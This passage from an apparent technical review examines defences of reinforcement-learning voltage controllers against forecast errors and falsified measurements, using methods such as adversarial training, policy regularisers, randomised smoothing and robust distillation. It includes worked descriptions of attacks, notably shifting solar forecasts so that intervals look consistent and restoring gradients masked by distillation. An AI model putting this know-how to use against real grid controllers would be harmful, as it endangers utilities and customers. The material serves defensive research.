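where $q$ comes from a ranked list of past errors, ignoring their signs. With 99 past errors and a target of 95%, $q$ is the 95th smallest. If the new error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, it has a 95% chance of being no larger than $q$. Suppose $q$ is 0.12 MW for a solar plant and the forecast is 0.80 MW. The interval then runs from 0.68 to 0.92 MW. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, which is useful for solar output.

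The past errors must be measured on data the model did not train on, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data. Chen and colleagues use EnbPI, which trains several forecasting models on different random samples of the past. It calculates the error for each past hour by combining only the models that did not train on that hour. Chen and colleagues set the target at 95%.

The 95% figure is an average and applies to each quantity separately. If a fifth of hours are cloudy, intervals could reach 95% coverage overall by containing the true solar output in every clear hour but only 75% of cloudy ones. The misses would then all occur in cloudy hours, when a warning would be most useful. If errors were independent from hour to hour, one plant's output would leave its interval at least once on about 71% of days. The ranking argument also assumes that new errors resemble old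 ones, which is only roughly true for weather and not true for errors caused by an attacker.

### Interval bounds as controller inputs

The controller uses deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method in which the actor outputs one definite action. Chen and colleagues add the lower and upper interval bounds to the state the controller receives. Let $x$ be the true loads and solar output, and $\ell$ and $u$ the bounds. Training against a worst case would aim for

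$$\max_a\ \min_{\ell\le x\le u} Q(s,x,a)$$

whereas the robust DDPG in effect aims for

$$\max_a\ Q(s,\ell,u,a)$$

The controller receives the forecast's uncertainty as input, but the second expression has no minimum, so training does not search the interval for the most harmful value. This is an ordinary Markov decision process with a few more inputs, although Chen and colleagues present it as a state-adversarial one.

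A controller trained against the worst case can act differently from one trained on average reward, as an invented example shows. Suppose a feeder's present tap setting puts 40 buses at 1.045 p.u. if solar output matches the forecast of 0.80 MW, and at 1.051 p.u. if it reaches the upper bound of 0.92 MW. With the PowerGym weights, the second case reduces the reward by 0.04, while lowering the taps by one step reduces it by 0.03. A controller trained against the worst case would lower the taps. If output comes close to the upper bound in only 4% of such hours, the average penalty for leaving the taps alone is about 0.0016, so a controller trained on average reward would not move them, even if it received both bounds as inputs.

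Researchers nevertheless use the label "adversarial". Chung and Zhang describe the method as min-max adversarial training that prepares the controller for worst-case conditions. Chen, Cai and Meliopoulos (2026), presenting the work under the same title at the IEEE Power & Energy Society General Meeting, still refer to modelling uncertainties as adversarial attacks.

Robust DDPG reportedly protects very well against ordinary forecast error. In their 2026 abstract, Chen and colleagues report that it had no voltage violations on three IEEE test cases. They compared it with ordinary DDPG, two other learning algorithms and mixed-integer conic programming, a conventional optimisation method that can handle on/off and tap decisions.

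It is less clear how much the bounds contributed. The training used actual load and solar values, and only the tests used forecasts. When a controller can see the true load, an interval around the forecast adds no information about the voltages its next action will produce, so training is unlikely to make it more cautious in response to the interval. The bounds may still have helped if the network relied on several related inputs, which would make an error in any one of them matter less. The 2026 abstract also mentions soft safety constraints, which penalise violations without forbidding them, and simulated training sets rich in important events. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the bounds only if ordinary DDPG had both. Testing a controller that received a fixed band of, say, 10% around each forecast would show whether the conformal calculation matters.

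Finding zero violations is also weaker evidence when fewer tests are run. For example, zero violations in 1,000 independent hours would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.3%. That rate might be acceptable for forecast errors, but an attacker could look for the conditions that cause violations and try to reproduce them.

### An adversary that changes line impedances

Liu and Wu (2020), in *Two-stage Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-VAR Control in Active Distribution Networks*, train a controller against an adversary to address inaccuracies in the network model. Utilities usually calculate a line's impedance from its wire type and length instead of measuring it on site. A controller trained on the resulting model may perform badly on the real network, but training one there from scratch would lead to serious mistakes. Liu and Wu therefore train the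 controller in simulation first and let it continue learning once it is in service.

During the simulated stage, the controller sets the reactive power of inverters and similar devices. The adversary sets an error for every line $ij$:

$$r_{ij}=r^0_{ij}+\Delta r_{ij},\qquad x_{ij}=x^0_{ij}+\Delta x_{ij}$$

where $r^0_{ij}$ and $x^0_{ij}$ are the resistance and reactance in the utility's model. Both players see the true voltages and power flows, so this is a zero-sum game. Liu and Wu limit the errors because a very strong adversary makes the controller too cautious and the training unstable, and because temperature and manufacturing differences can change a real line only so much.

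Liu and Wu found, as others had, that training the two sides separately converged poorly. When each side has its own critic, the other side is part of the environment, and the critic's estimates go out of date whenever that other side changes. Their method uses one critic, $Q(s,a_p,a_o)$, which takes the actions of both the controller and the adversary as inputs. One critic is enough because the adversary gains whatever the controller loses. The method converged about as fast as ordinary training, while a version with separate critics took longer to reach the same reward. Before the controller goes into service, they average the critic's estimates over the adversary's actions and remove the adversary.

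The second-stage tests used simulated 33-bus and 69-bus networks with the correct impedances. All three learned controllers used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards some randomness in the actions. Results are averages over five training runs. The violation score is the sum of the squared distances by which bus voltages fall outside the limits. The table shows performance at the start of the second stage.

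| Controller | 33-bus: power loss (MW) | 33-bus: violation score | 69-bus: power loss (MW) | 69-bus: violation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 2.39 | 0.00358 | 1.72 | 0.00174 |
| Ordinary training on the inaccurate model | 0.808 | 0.00181 | 0.384 | 0.00034 |
| Adversarial training on the inaccurate model | 0.693 | 0.00110 | 0.415 | 0.00007 |
| Conventional optimiser with the inaccurate model | 0.921 | 0.00219 | 0.311 | 0.00118 |
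| Ideal solution with the correct model | 0.649 | 0 | 0.348 | 0 |

Ordinary training in simulation produced most of the improvement over a controller with no earlier training. On the 33-bus network, it removed about 1.58 MW of power loss, and adding the adversary removed another 0.12 MW. The adversary also reduced the standard deviation of the initial power loss across the five runs from 0.108 to 0.007 MW. This predictability matters to a utility that will deploy only one trained controller.

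On the 69-bus network, training with the adversary reduced the violation score by 79% but increased the initial power loss by 0.031 MW. Liu and Wu write that the advantages on the 33-bus network carry over to the other cases, but this isn't true of the initial power loss. The conventional optimiser had a lower loss than the ideal solution only because it broke the voltage limits.

Squaring the voltage violations makes the percentage improvements look larger than the reductions in the violations themselves. If the same buses stayed outside the limits and every violation shrank by the same proportion, a 79% fall in the score would mean violations 54% smaller, and the 39% fall on the 33-bus network would mean violations 22% smaller. The remaining score on that network, 0.0011, could come from one bus 0.033 p.u. outside the limits or from ten buses each about 0.010 p.u. outside them.

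Because the adversary can choose new errors at every step, this formulation is more pessimistic than a robust MDP with one fixed but unknown set of impedances. Liu and Wu did not compare against a controller trained with random impedance errors of the same size, so variety in the training conditions alone might explain the benefit, as it might in Chung and Zhang's experiment. They also tested with the correct impedances rather than the most harmful ones within the permitted range, so the results show how well the controller adapted to one mismatch on each network.

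Continuing to train a controller in service helps when the network model has a wrong impedance, because the controller gradually adapts to how the real network responds. It could also make the controller more vulnerable to attack. Liu and Wu calculate the reward from measured voltages and power injections, so an attacker who falsified these measurements would distort the controller's current decision and, through training, its later ones. A controller whose parameters stay fixed in operation avoids the second effect.

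### Missing measurements and cautious critics

Many distribution networks have few meters, so the same measurements can correspond to many true states, some much closer to a voltage limit than others. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inverter-based Volt-Var Control*, Liu, Guo and Xu (2024) trained controllers that received only the power entering the network and a few voltages, a total of 4, 6 and 11 measurements on networks of 33, 69 and 118 buses. Their critic estimates the 20th percentile of the voltage reward, the value that the outcome falls below only 20% of the time, whereas an ordinary critic averages over the possible states.

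Suppose one action usually causes no violation but has a 30% chance of a penalty of 5, while another always brings a penalty of 2. An ordinary critic ranks the first higher because its average is −1.5, compared with −2 for the second. The cautious critic ranks the second higher because it compares 20th percentiles, which are −5 for the first and −2 for the second. In simulations, the controllers performed almost as well as one with complete measurements.

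Unlike the robust DDPG, this method is pessimistic, but its pessimism depends on how often things go wrong in the training data. If the first action had only a 10% chance of costing 5, its 20th percentile would be 0 and the cautious critic would rank it higher too. An attacker who could cause the bad case at will would make that 10% irrelevant. Using only four measurements gives an attacker fewer channels to compromise, but it also gives the utility fewer other readings to check them against.

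Liu and colleagues say they use "robust" for uncertainty caused by missing information. *Enhancing the Tolerance of Voltage Regulation to Cyber Contingencies* (2024), which tests a controller on networks of 33 and 141 buses, is more ambiguous. Its "cyber contingencies" are missing data, noise and delays, which either an intruder or a faulty radio link could cause. The study does not model an attacker who chooses which data are lost or when.

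### One controller under random errors and chosen attacks

The effect of an attacker choosing the errors is easiest to see when the same controller is tested against both random errors and attacks. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) made this comparison in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, using a topology controller for a 14-bus grid in Grid2Op. They had not trained the controller against attacks, so the study shows how the effects of errors and attacks differ, not how well a defence works. The results are averages over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps (four weeks).

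Three methods produced the false measurements. The first imitates random failures in the measurement system. At each step, with a set probability, a randomly chosen value becomes zero or is multiplied by a random factor, and it stays wrong for half an hour on average. The second is a gradient attack that uses projected gradient descent (PGD) at every step to make the controller's preferred action less attractive. It estimates the gradients from the controller's outputs and may change each value by up to 10%, a limit taken from earlier work suggesting that a utility's usual data checks miss changes of that size. The third method trains an adversary by reinforcement learning to decide when and how to attack.

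| Source of errors | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Total reward and steps survived, compared with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% chance of a new error per step | 6.1 | Above 90% |
| Random, new error at every step | 33.7 | Not always above 90% |
| Gradient attack | 1.7 | Above 90% |
| Learned adversary | 53.4 | Below 30% |

The gradient attack changed fewer actions than even the milder random errors, and the new actions were more similar to the original ones. A deliberate attack can be weaker than ordinary bad data because lowering the best action's score changes nothing until another action scores higher, and the second-best action may be nearly as good. Wan and colleagues' untargeted attack on emergency control was similarly weak.

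The learned adversary reduced the controller's reward and survival time much more than random errors did, even when a new random error was added at every step. With random errors that frequent, about six values would be wrong at any moment, and the controller changed 63% as many actions per 1,000 steps as it did under the learned adversary. The timing and choice of the errors therefore seem to matter more than the number of changed decisions.

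The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the learned adversary could also replace up to three values with zero or a very large number. The random errors included zeros but not very large numbers, and the gradient attack couldn't make either kind of replacement. A simple range check would catch a very large number, so some of the damage may come from readings that a real control room would reject. A fairer test would give all three methods the same limits and report how often the learned adversary used each kind of change.

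### Correlated errors and falsified forecasts

A controller that fails under random errors will also fail against an attacker able to produce the same errors. But a controller that withstands random errors may still fail against an attacker, who can make the errors add up instead of partly cancelling. This difference grows with the number of measurements. Suppose 20 solar plants each have a 95% forecast interval of ±0.1 MW. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, the error in their total output stays within about ±0.45 MW 95% of the time. An attacker who moves every forecast to the same end of its interval creates an error of 2 MW. For $N$ equal plants, the attacker's error is $\sqrt N$ times the 95% limit for random errors, or about 4.5 times here. Real forecast errors are partly correlated, since one bank of cloud can cover a whole feeder, and this narrows the gap. Tests that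 draw each error independently miss the large total errors that either shared weather or an attacker can cause.

The attacker need not stay inside the intervals either. A utility could flag values outside their intervals, but with 95% intervals for 20 plants it would expect one false alarm an hour. It would probably set a wider limit, which would let the attacker make larger changes without being flagged.

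An attacker can also make the intervals wrong by falsifying the weather data that go into the forecast. The centre of the interval moves with the forecast, but its width, which comes from past errors, stays the same. In the earlier example, false data might lower the forecast from 0.80 to 0.50 MW. The controller would then receive an interval of 0.38 to 0.62 MW while the true output was still 0.80 MW. Because the forecast and both bounds would be consistent with one another, nothing in these three inputs would suggest a need for caution. Chen and colleagues found no violations in tests with ordinary forecast errors, but those tests don't show how their controller would respond to this attack.

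## Smoothing the controller's output and robust distillation

Adversarial training exposes a controller to false readings so that it learns to respond to them. A more direct defence limits how much the controller's action can change when its readings change slightly. In the SA-MDP, an attack does not reduce the reward of a controller that acts the same way on the true and the false reading. Engineers can limit the change in action by adding a penalty during training, averaging the controller's output over noisy copies of its readings, or training a second network to copy the controller. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from video games and simulated robots.

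### The bound on lost value

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang and colleagues measure a change in the policy by the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. Suppose a controller holds the taps with probability 0.7 and raises them with probability 0.3 given the true reading, and a false reading changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is then 0.1.

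They prove that

$$\max_s\bigl\{V^\pi(s)-\tilde V^\pi(s)\bigr\}\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\bigr)$$

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}$$

The left side is the value that the worst adversary can take away, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value the reward can take. If no permitted false reading changes the action probabilities much, the loss can't be large.

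The constant $\alpha$ is so large that the bound is seldom useful for a particular controller. At $\gamma=0.95$, $\alpha$ is 762 times $R_{\max}$. PowerGym rewards are never positive, so even the most harmful attack can't reduce the discounted return by more than $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 times $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if the action probabilities change by less than 2.6 percentage points. At Chung and Zhang's $\gamma$ of 0.995, the threshold is 0.25 points. For a controller that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, the change is either 0 or 100 points, so the bound is uninformative if any permitted false reading changes an action.

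The bound is more useful as a reason to reduce the change in the action during training. But a controller that loses little reward under attack can still earn little overall. In the earlier two-state example, treating the two readings more alike raises the total reward under attack and lowers the total without an attack by the same amount, until the controller ignores its readings. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the penalty to the ordinary training objective with an adjustable weight, so that the controller still has to earn rewards.

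### Penalties for stochastic, deterministic and Q-learning policies

A controller trained with PPO chooses at random around a preferred action. For a continuous device such as an inverter, the network outputs a mean $\mu(s)$, and the action is that mean plus Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$. The total variation distance is awkward to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues turn to the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, which limits it:

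$$D_{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}}$$

When the noise is the same for every reading, the divergence depends only on the means, and the penalty becomes

$$R_{\text{PPO}}=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\bigr)$$

where the sum runs over the states the controller visits in training. Suppose an inverter's mean setting is 0.30 for the true reading and 0.34 for the most harmful false one, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The divergence is $\tfrac12(0.04/0.1)^2=0.08$, so the total variation distance is at most 0.20. (The exact value is 0.16.)

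With DDPG, which outputs one definite action, any change in the action, however slight, would count as a distance of 1. Zhang and colleagues get round this by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the action, which makes the distance roughly proportional to the change when the change is small:

$$R_{\text{DDPG}}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac1\sigma\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\|_2$$

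Training only has to keep the change in the action small, and the noise can wait until the controller is in operation. (For a distance that runs from 0 to 1, the factor should be half as large. This makes no difference to training, because the penalty has an adjustable weight anyway.)

For a deep Q-network, the aim is to keep the same action on top. If $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value at the true state, the penalty is

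$$R_{\text{DQN}}=\sum_s\max\Bigl\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*}\bigl[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\bigr],\,-c\Bigr\}$$

where $c$ is a small positive number. Let $c=1$, and suppose a regulator should hold its taps at the true voltage. If the worst false reading gives holding a Q-value of −6.0 and raising −5.5, the controller would raise, and the penalty is 0.5. Training lowers the penalty until holding leads by 1 even at that reading. After that the penalty stays at −1 and no longer affects the network.

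This version is crude for tap changers because it counts moving a regulator from position 5 to 6 as much as moving it from 5 to −16, although the first error hardly matters and the second could push a whole feeder out of its limits. The PPO and DDPG penalties, by contrast, grow with the size of the error.

Each penalty contains a maximum over all permitted false readings, and training has to find or bound that maximum before reducing it. For the PPO penalty, an ordinary gradient search that starts at the true reading never moves, because the difference the penalty measures is zero there and so is its gradient. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) avoids this by adding random noise to each step of the search, but it can miss a harmful reading that an attacker may find. Convex relaxation replaces the nonlinear parts of the network with simpler bounds and computes a number that the penalty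 can't exceed for any permitted reading.

### Tests on simulated robots and video games

Zhang and colleagues tested all three penalties. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes for some of their tasks. In the robot tasks (Humanoid, Hopper and Ant), "attacked" rewards are those under the most harmful of five attacks, and the penalty uses SGLD. In the Atari games (Freeway and Road Runner), the attack is 10-step PGD and the penalty uses convex relaxation.

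| Task | Algorithm | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | With penalty, no attack | With penalty, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | PPO | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3,168 | 733 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Ant | DDPG | 1,487 | 142 | 2,186 | 2,007 |
| Freeway | DQN | 34.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 45,534 | 0 | 44,638 | 44,732 |

The penalty helped in every row, but on Hopper the attack still cut the reward by 60%. These results are less likely to depend on luck than most of the grid results, because Zhang and colleagues trained the PPO controllers at least 15 times and the DDPG controllers 11 times for each robot task.

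The false readings were small, however. On Humanoid and Hopper, the bound was 0.075 after scaling each measurement to a standard range. If a bus voltage has a standard deviation of 0.02 p.u. and is scaled by that amount, 0.075 corresponds to 0.0015 p.u. Chung and Zhang's bound of 0.1 p.u. is about 67 times as large. A controller can safely react the same way to two voltages 0.0015 p.u. apart, but not to two that are 0.1 p.u. apart.

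Ordinary adversarial training did badly in the same experiments. A PPO controller attacked during half of its training steps scored only 234 on Humanoid even when it was not under attack. Zhang and colleagues warn against putting false states into the memory the controller learns from, but Chung and Zhang did this on their feeder with apparent success. Delaying the start of the attacks may have helped. They did not train a controller with a policy regulariser, so their experiment can't show which method suits a feeder better.

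Convex relaxation can also prove that no permitted false reading would change a particular decision. It did so for every decision in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of decisions in Bank Heist and 47.5% in Road Runner. The attacks left the Road Runner score unchanged, so a missing proof doesn't mean that a harmful reading exists. Zhang and colleagues didn't extend the proof to the total reward. They consider this impossible for most tasks, because one changed action affects everything that follows in ways too complicated to bound.

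### When a gentler response helps

A smaller response to each reading can also make a grid less safe. Let $y$ be the deviation of a bus voltage from its nominal value, in p.u., and let $d$ be the deviation that loads and solar output would cause if the controller did nothing. The controller supplies reactive power $q$, and each unit of it changes the voltage by $X$:

$$y=d+Xq$$

The controller responds in proportion to its reading, which contains a false part $e$ of at most $\delta$ in either direction:

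$$q=-k(y+e)$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $y=(d-Xke)/(1+Xk)$. For a positive $d$, the attacker does the most harm by making the reading too low, $e=-\delta$, and the deviation is

$$y_{\text{worst}}=\frac{d+Xk\,\delta}{1+Xk}$$

This is a weighted average of the disturbance $d$ and the falsification $\delta$. With no control, $Xk=0$ and the deviation is $d$. As the gain grows, the deviation approaches $\delta$.

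The table uses $d=0.06$ and a voltage limit of 0.05.

| Response | No attack | $\delta=0.02$ | $\delta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ($Xk=0$) | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Gentle ($Xk=0.25$) | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.068 |
| Strong ($Xk=1$) | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.080 |

With a falsification of 0.02, only the strong response keeps the voltage inside the limit. With a falsification of 0.1, the gentle response is better than the strong one, but doing nothing would be better still. No gain can meet the limit in this second case, because any weighted average of 0.06 and 0.1 is above 0.05. The two responses perform equally when the falsification $\delta$ equals the disturbance $d$, so a gentler response helps only when $\delta$ exceeds $d$.

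A policy regulariser doesn't by itself account for this. It penalises the change in $q$ that a false reading causes, and a smaller gain always reduces that change. At $\delta=0.02$, moving from the strong to the gentle response cuts the extra deviation due to the attack from 0.010 to 0.004, so the controller looks more robust, but the total voltage deviation under attack rises from 0.040 to 0.052. The reward term in training should discourage this change, but only if the penalty's weight is small enough and the training days contain disturbances of this size.

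Capping the total response can work better than reducing the gain. Suppose the controller keeps $Xk=1$ but may shift the voltage by at most 0.015. The deviation is then 0.045 without an attack, 0.045 at $\delta=0.02$ and 0.075 at $\delta=0.1$. The first two deviations are smaller than those under the gentle response. The cap resembles Kumar and Ravikumar's clipping of commands and has the same weakness, that the limit must suit the feeder. If the disturbance were 0.08 instead of 0.06, the deviation without an attack would be 0.065 with the cap and 0.040 without it.

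A real feeder has many buses, and a learned controller can respond weakly to small deviations and strongly to large ones, so it may find a better compromise than any single gain. But its designers would still need to check the voltages under attack at several values of $\delta$, as well as how much the action changes.

### Volt-VAR control with several agents

Yang, Liu and Wu (2024), in *IEEE Transactions on Smart Grid*, applied a policy regulariser to Volt-VAR control by several learned controllers, or agents. According to Chung and Zhang, the method coordinates solar inverters using soft actor-critic. An attention mechanism, which lets a network change how it weights its inputs from moment to moment, identifies the agents that matter most for voltage control. The regulariser limits how much a perturbation changes each action distribution, much like the PPO penalty above.

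Even when each agent's error is limited, an attacker can make the errors add up to a larger effect, as with falsified solar forecasts. If false readings at 20 inverters each raise the voltage at the end of the feeder by 0.001 p.u., together they raise it by 0.02 p.u., enough to take a bus from 1.035 to 1.055 p.u. The penalty's weight has to reflect the number of agents an attacker could mislead at once.

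Random perturbations are a poor test of a smoothed multi-agent controller. Chung and Zhang object that most studies of robust voltage control have used them, even though they ignore the controller's particular sensitivities. A stronger test would be to train the same agents with and without the regulariser and compare their voltage violations under coordinated attacks of increasing size. Li, Ma and colleagues came closest to this in their energy-scheduling study, but they measured the benefit in money rather than voltage violations.

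Large groups of inverters raise a further difficulty, because each agent's best response depends on what all the others do. *A Robust Mean-Field Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Perturbations on Agent States* (2024) has each agent respond to the average behaviour of the others, which keeps training practical with many agents. A policy regulariser added to the actor's objective penalises acting differently on clean and attacked states. In the experiments, the agents withstood false observations and stayed competitive without them. The paper also finds that the game between the agents and their attackers may have no Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Training may then have no stable outcome, although the paper proves that the agents can defend against the perturbations.

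### Randomised smoothing

A policy regulariser reduces sensitivity during training, but it guarantees nothing about a particular decision unless one also computes a bound, such as the convex one. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for any network, including one whose inner workings are unknown. The controller makes many copies of its reading $s$, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every measurement in every copy, and runs the network on each. It then uses the average output for a continuous device, or the most common output for a device with fixed settings.

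The guarantee relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of the true reading and those of the false one. If the false reading differs from the true one by $\eta$, the two sets of copies follow Gaussian distributions whose centres are a distance $\|\eta\|_2$ apart. (This is the ordinary length of $\eta$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Their total variation distance is $2\Phi(\|\eta\|_2/2\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The average of any output that varies over a range of width $W$ therefore changes by at most

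$$W\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\eta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right]$$

With $\sigma=0.05$ p.u. and one bus's reading falsified by 0.02 p.u., an inverter's average setting can move by at most 16% of its range, however erratic the original neural network is.

For a vote, a sharper version of the argument gives a radius inside which the winner can't change:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr]$$

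Here $p_A$ is the share of noisy copies that yield the winning action and $p_B$ is the share that yield the runner-up. If 90% yield "hold", the other 10% yield "raise" and $\sigma=0.05$, the radius is 0.064 p.u. The controller will still choose "hold" if an attacker changes one reading by up to 0.064 p.u., or ten readings by 0.02 p.u. each.

Randomised smoothing does not create a safety margin where the decision has none. Suppose the controller should lower the taps when a bus exceeds 1.05 p.u., and the bus is at 1.04 p.u. With $\sigma=0.05$, about 42% of the noisy copies put the bus above 1.05, so the controller lowers the taps for those and holds for the other 58%. The formula gives a radius of 0.01 p.u., which is exactly the distance to the threshold.

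The number of measurements is a bigger obstacle on a grid. An attacker who changes 100 readings by 0.02 p.u. each creates a perturbation of length 0.2 p.u. To certify a 90% vote against it, $\sigma$ must be at least 0.156 p.u., about 1.5 times the width of the permitted band. With that much noise, the network cannot identify which bus is outside its limits. It can still estimate the general voltage level, because averaging 100 readings reduces the noise to 0.016 p.u. Smoothing may therefore suit a regulator that serves a whole feeder better than an inverter responsible for one bus.

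The controller estimates $p_A$ from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level. If 100 out of 100 copies agree, $p_A$ is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to $1.5\,\sigma$ even with a unanimous vote. More copies would allow a larger radius. A controller that acts once an hour has time to run its network a few hundred times per decision, but one that corrects frequency every fraction of a second may not.

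The certificate covers only the action at one step. It does not promise that the action is a good one or that the voltages will stay within their limits. One can get a guarantee for a whole day if the controller draws one noisy copy at each step and acts on it. Its action probabilities are then averages over all possible noisy copies, and the divergences from successive steps add up. With one false reading of at most $\delta$, each step contributes at most $\tfrac12(\delta/\sigma)^2$. For $\delta=0.005$, $\sigma=0.05$ and 24 steps, the total is 0.12, and the inequality between the two distances gives

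$$D_{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\times0.12}\approx0.245$$

No attack of this size can therefore raise the probability of a voltage violation during the day by more than 24.5 percentage points. This limits physical harm even against an attacker who adapts during the day, as long as the attacker can't predict the noise. But the limit is weak for such a small falsification, and with 100 false readings the formula gives a number above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

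These certificates would complement the usual grid tests. Neither Chung and Zhang nor Dini and colleagues computed one, so a different attack within the same bound might still succeed against their controllers.

### Robust distillation

Distillation trains a second network, the student, to copy the choices of an existing one, the teacher. *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Ong and colleagues, 2020) uses it to make a controller less sensitive to small changes in its input without attacking it during training. The student learns from recorded pairs of states and teacher outputs, and its training loss pushes it towards choices that are harder for such changes to overturn.

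Let $a^T$ be the action the teacher chooses in state $s$, and $\pi(s,a)$ the probability the student gives to action $a$. The gap is the student's probability for $a^T$ minus its probability for another action $a$:

$$G(s)=\pi(s,a^T)-\pi(s,a)$$

The student keeps the teacher's choice as long as this is positive for every other action. For a small perturbation $\eta$, the gap under attack is approximately

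$$G(s+\eta)\approx G(s)+\eta\cdot\nabla_s G(s)$$

The defender can widen the gap $G(s)$ or shrink its gradient $\nabla_sG(s)$, which measures how strongly each reading affects it. Qu and colleagues do both with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{gap}}+\beta\left\|\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{gap}}}{\partial s}\right\|_F$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{gap}}=-\pi(s,a^T)^{\eta_0}\,H,\qquad H=-\sum_{a\ne a^T}p_a\log p_a,\qquad p_a=\frac{\pi(s,a)}{1-\pi(s,a^T)}$$

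The first part rewards the student for giving the teacher's action a high probability and for spreading the remaining probability evenly over the other actions. The entropy $H$ is largest when the spread is even. The constant $\eta_0$, between 0 and 1, balances these two aims. The second part penalises the Jacobian of the gap loss, which lists how much that loss changes with each input, with weight $\beta$.

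For example, suppose a network gives "hold" a probability of 0.50, "raise" 0.45 and "lower" 0.05. The gap between "hold" and the next most likely action is 0.05. A student that gives these actions 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 also chooses "hold", but with a gap of 0.25. With $\eta_0=1/3$, the student's gap loss is −0.55 and the first network's is −0.26, so training favours the student's probabilities. An attack that reduces the gap by 0.20 would change the first network's action but not the student's. Halving the first network's Jacobian would halve that reduction to about 0.10, which would still be enough to change its action.

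Qu and colleagues tested the method on five Atari games. They trained each teacher on 4 million frames and recorded 100,000 decisions, using 90% to train the student and the rest to check it. The table gives the student's average scores over 50 episodes. The bounds are fractions of the range of pixel brightness.

| Game | No attack | PGD, 10 steps, bound 1/255 | PGD, 50 steps, bound 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
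| Bank Heist | 1,617 | 1,621 | 1,606 |
| Boxing | 74.2 | 81.9 | 77.6 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 34.0 | 32.8 |
| Pong | 20.7 | 21.0 | 17.1 |
| Road Runner | 29,252 | 32,076 | 30,622 |

Under the same attacks, the teachers scored almost nothing on Freeway and Road Runner and lost every point on Pong. The students' slightly higher scores under attack are probably noise, since the Road Runner scores have standard deviations of 5,000 to 8,000 points. The students scored below their teachers on Boxing and Road Runner even without an attack. Qu and colleagues report that training took 18 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 68 seconds for adversarial training with 20-step PGD.

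Qu and colleagues' comparison with Zhang and colleagues' penalty is less informative, because the two groups started from different learning algorithms and the differences in score can't be attributed to the defence alone. Under the 10-step attack, the penalty with convex relaxation scored 44,732 on Road Runner, well above the distilled student, but the student did better on Bank Heist and Freeway. One entry also appears to be an error. Qu and colleagues give the undefended controller's Bank Heist score under attack as 564.0, where Zhang and colleagues report 56.4. If 56.4 is correct, the undefended controller kept 4% of its score, not 43%.

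The results also depend on $\beta$. On Road Runner, only $\beta=0.01$ kept the student robust to every attack, but the list of settings gives 0.1, so it isn't clear which value produced the main results. With $\beta$ of 10 or more, the student stopped copying its teacher accurately, so its Bank Heist score fell to nearly zero even without an attack.

### Carlini and Wagner's objection

An earlier method, defensive distillation, seemed to protect image classifiers until Carlini and Wagner examined it in 2016. It also trains a second network on the outputs of the first. Both networks turn raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities using a temperature $T$:

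$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Training uses a high temperature, such as 100, and operation uses 1. The raw scores stay the same, so in operation the probabilities are extremely close to 0 or 1 and barely respond to small changes in the input. Their gradient therefore gives an attacker almost no information about how to change the input.

Carlini and Wagner objected that the distilled network was still as easy to fool as an ordinary one. An attacker can defeat it by dividing the raw scores by $T$, as in training, which restores the gradient. Researchers call this problem gradient masking because the defence hides the direction of a harmful change without removing the change.

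A voltage controller could have the same fault. Suppose the raw score for "hold" leads the scores for "raise" and "lower" by 500. The other two actions then each have a probability of about $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is also zero, so FGSM leaves the readings unchanged. But if the lead over "raise" shrinks by 300 for every 0.01 p.u. of voltage error, an error of 0.02 p.u. changes the decision to "raise". An attacker who looks at the raw scores would find this error at once.

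Robust distillation is open to the same objection of gradient masking because it deliberately shrinks the gradient. Qu and colleagues count the weaker gradient information as an advantage, since it makes harmful readings harder to compute. In response to the concern about masking, they cite earlier work which found that widening the gap alleviates it. The idea is that when the gap is wide and the gradient is small, an attacker has to change the input a lot to reverse the decision.

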